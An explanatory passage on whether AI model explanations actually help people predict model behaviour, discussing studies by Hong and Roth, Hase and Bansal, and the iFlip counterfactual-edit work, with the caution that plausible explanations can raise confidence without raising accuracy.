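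With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth describe this as a measurable gain, but they report no significance test, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The result also depended on how the question had changed. When the change only added background facts, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When it altered a condition, for example by raising the sea level by 4,000 metres in a question about Mount Fuji, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations often didn't mention the altered condition. In some cases they misled people. For example, one participant gave up a correct prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail.

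Hong and Roth found much larger gains when language models made the predictions. But these judges could decline to answer, and a refusal counted as an error. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it received GPT-4's explanations. The share of questions it answered rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, but its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. About 29 of the 33 points came from answering more often. The judges' predictions also matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for a user study.

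A plausible explanation can raise readers' confidence, trust and satisfaction without improving their accuracy, because they compare it with their own reasoning. If an explanation of the imaginary classifier that relies only on "film" or "movie" highlighted "superb" and "moving", it would satisfy readers and make the classifier seem sensible. They would then predict the wrong label for "A superb and moving movie", with more confidence than before.

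An explanation that matches what people already think gives them little new information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a model helped people judge the sentiment of texts. Except on book reviews, the explanations added almost nothing useful to the information people already used. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

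Ratings are a poor way to choose an explanation method. When Hase and Bansal asked participants how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, the ratings did not reliably indicate who would predict the model's behaviour correctly. On film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Human ratings are still common, and Wang and colleagues used them to assess counterfactual edits in the iFlip study. One example in their instructions to participants changes "lower profits this quarter" to "lower profits this sports quarter", which moves a news item from business to sports. A reader might rate this edit badly because the phrase makes no sense, but the edit would show a developer that adding a single word changed the label.
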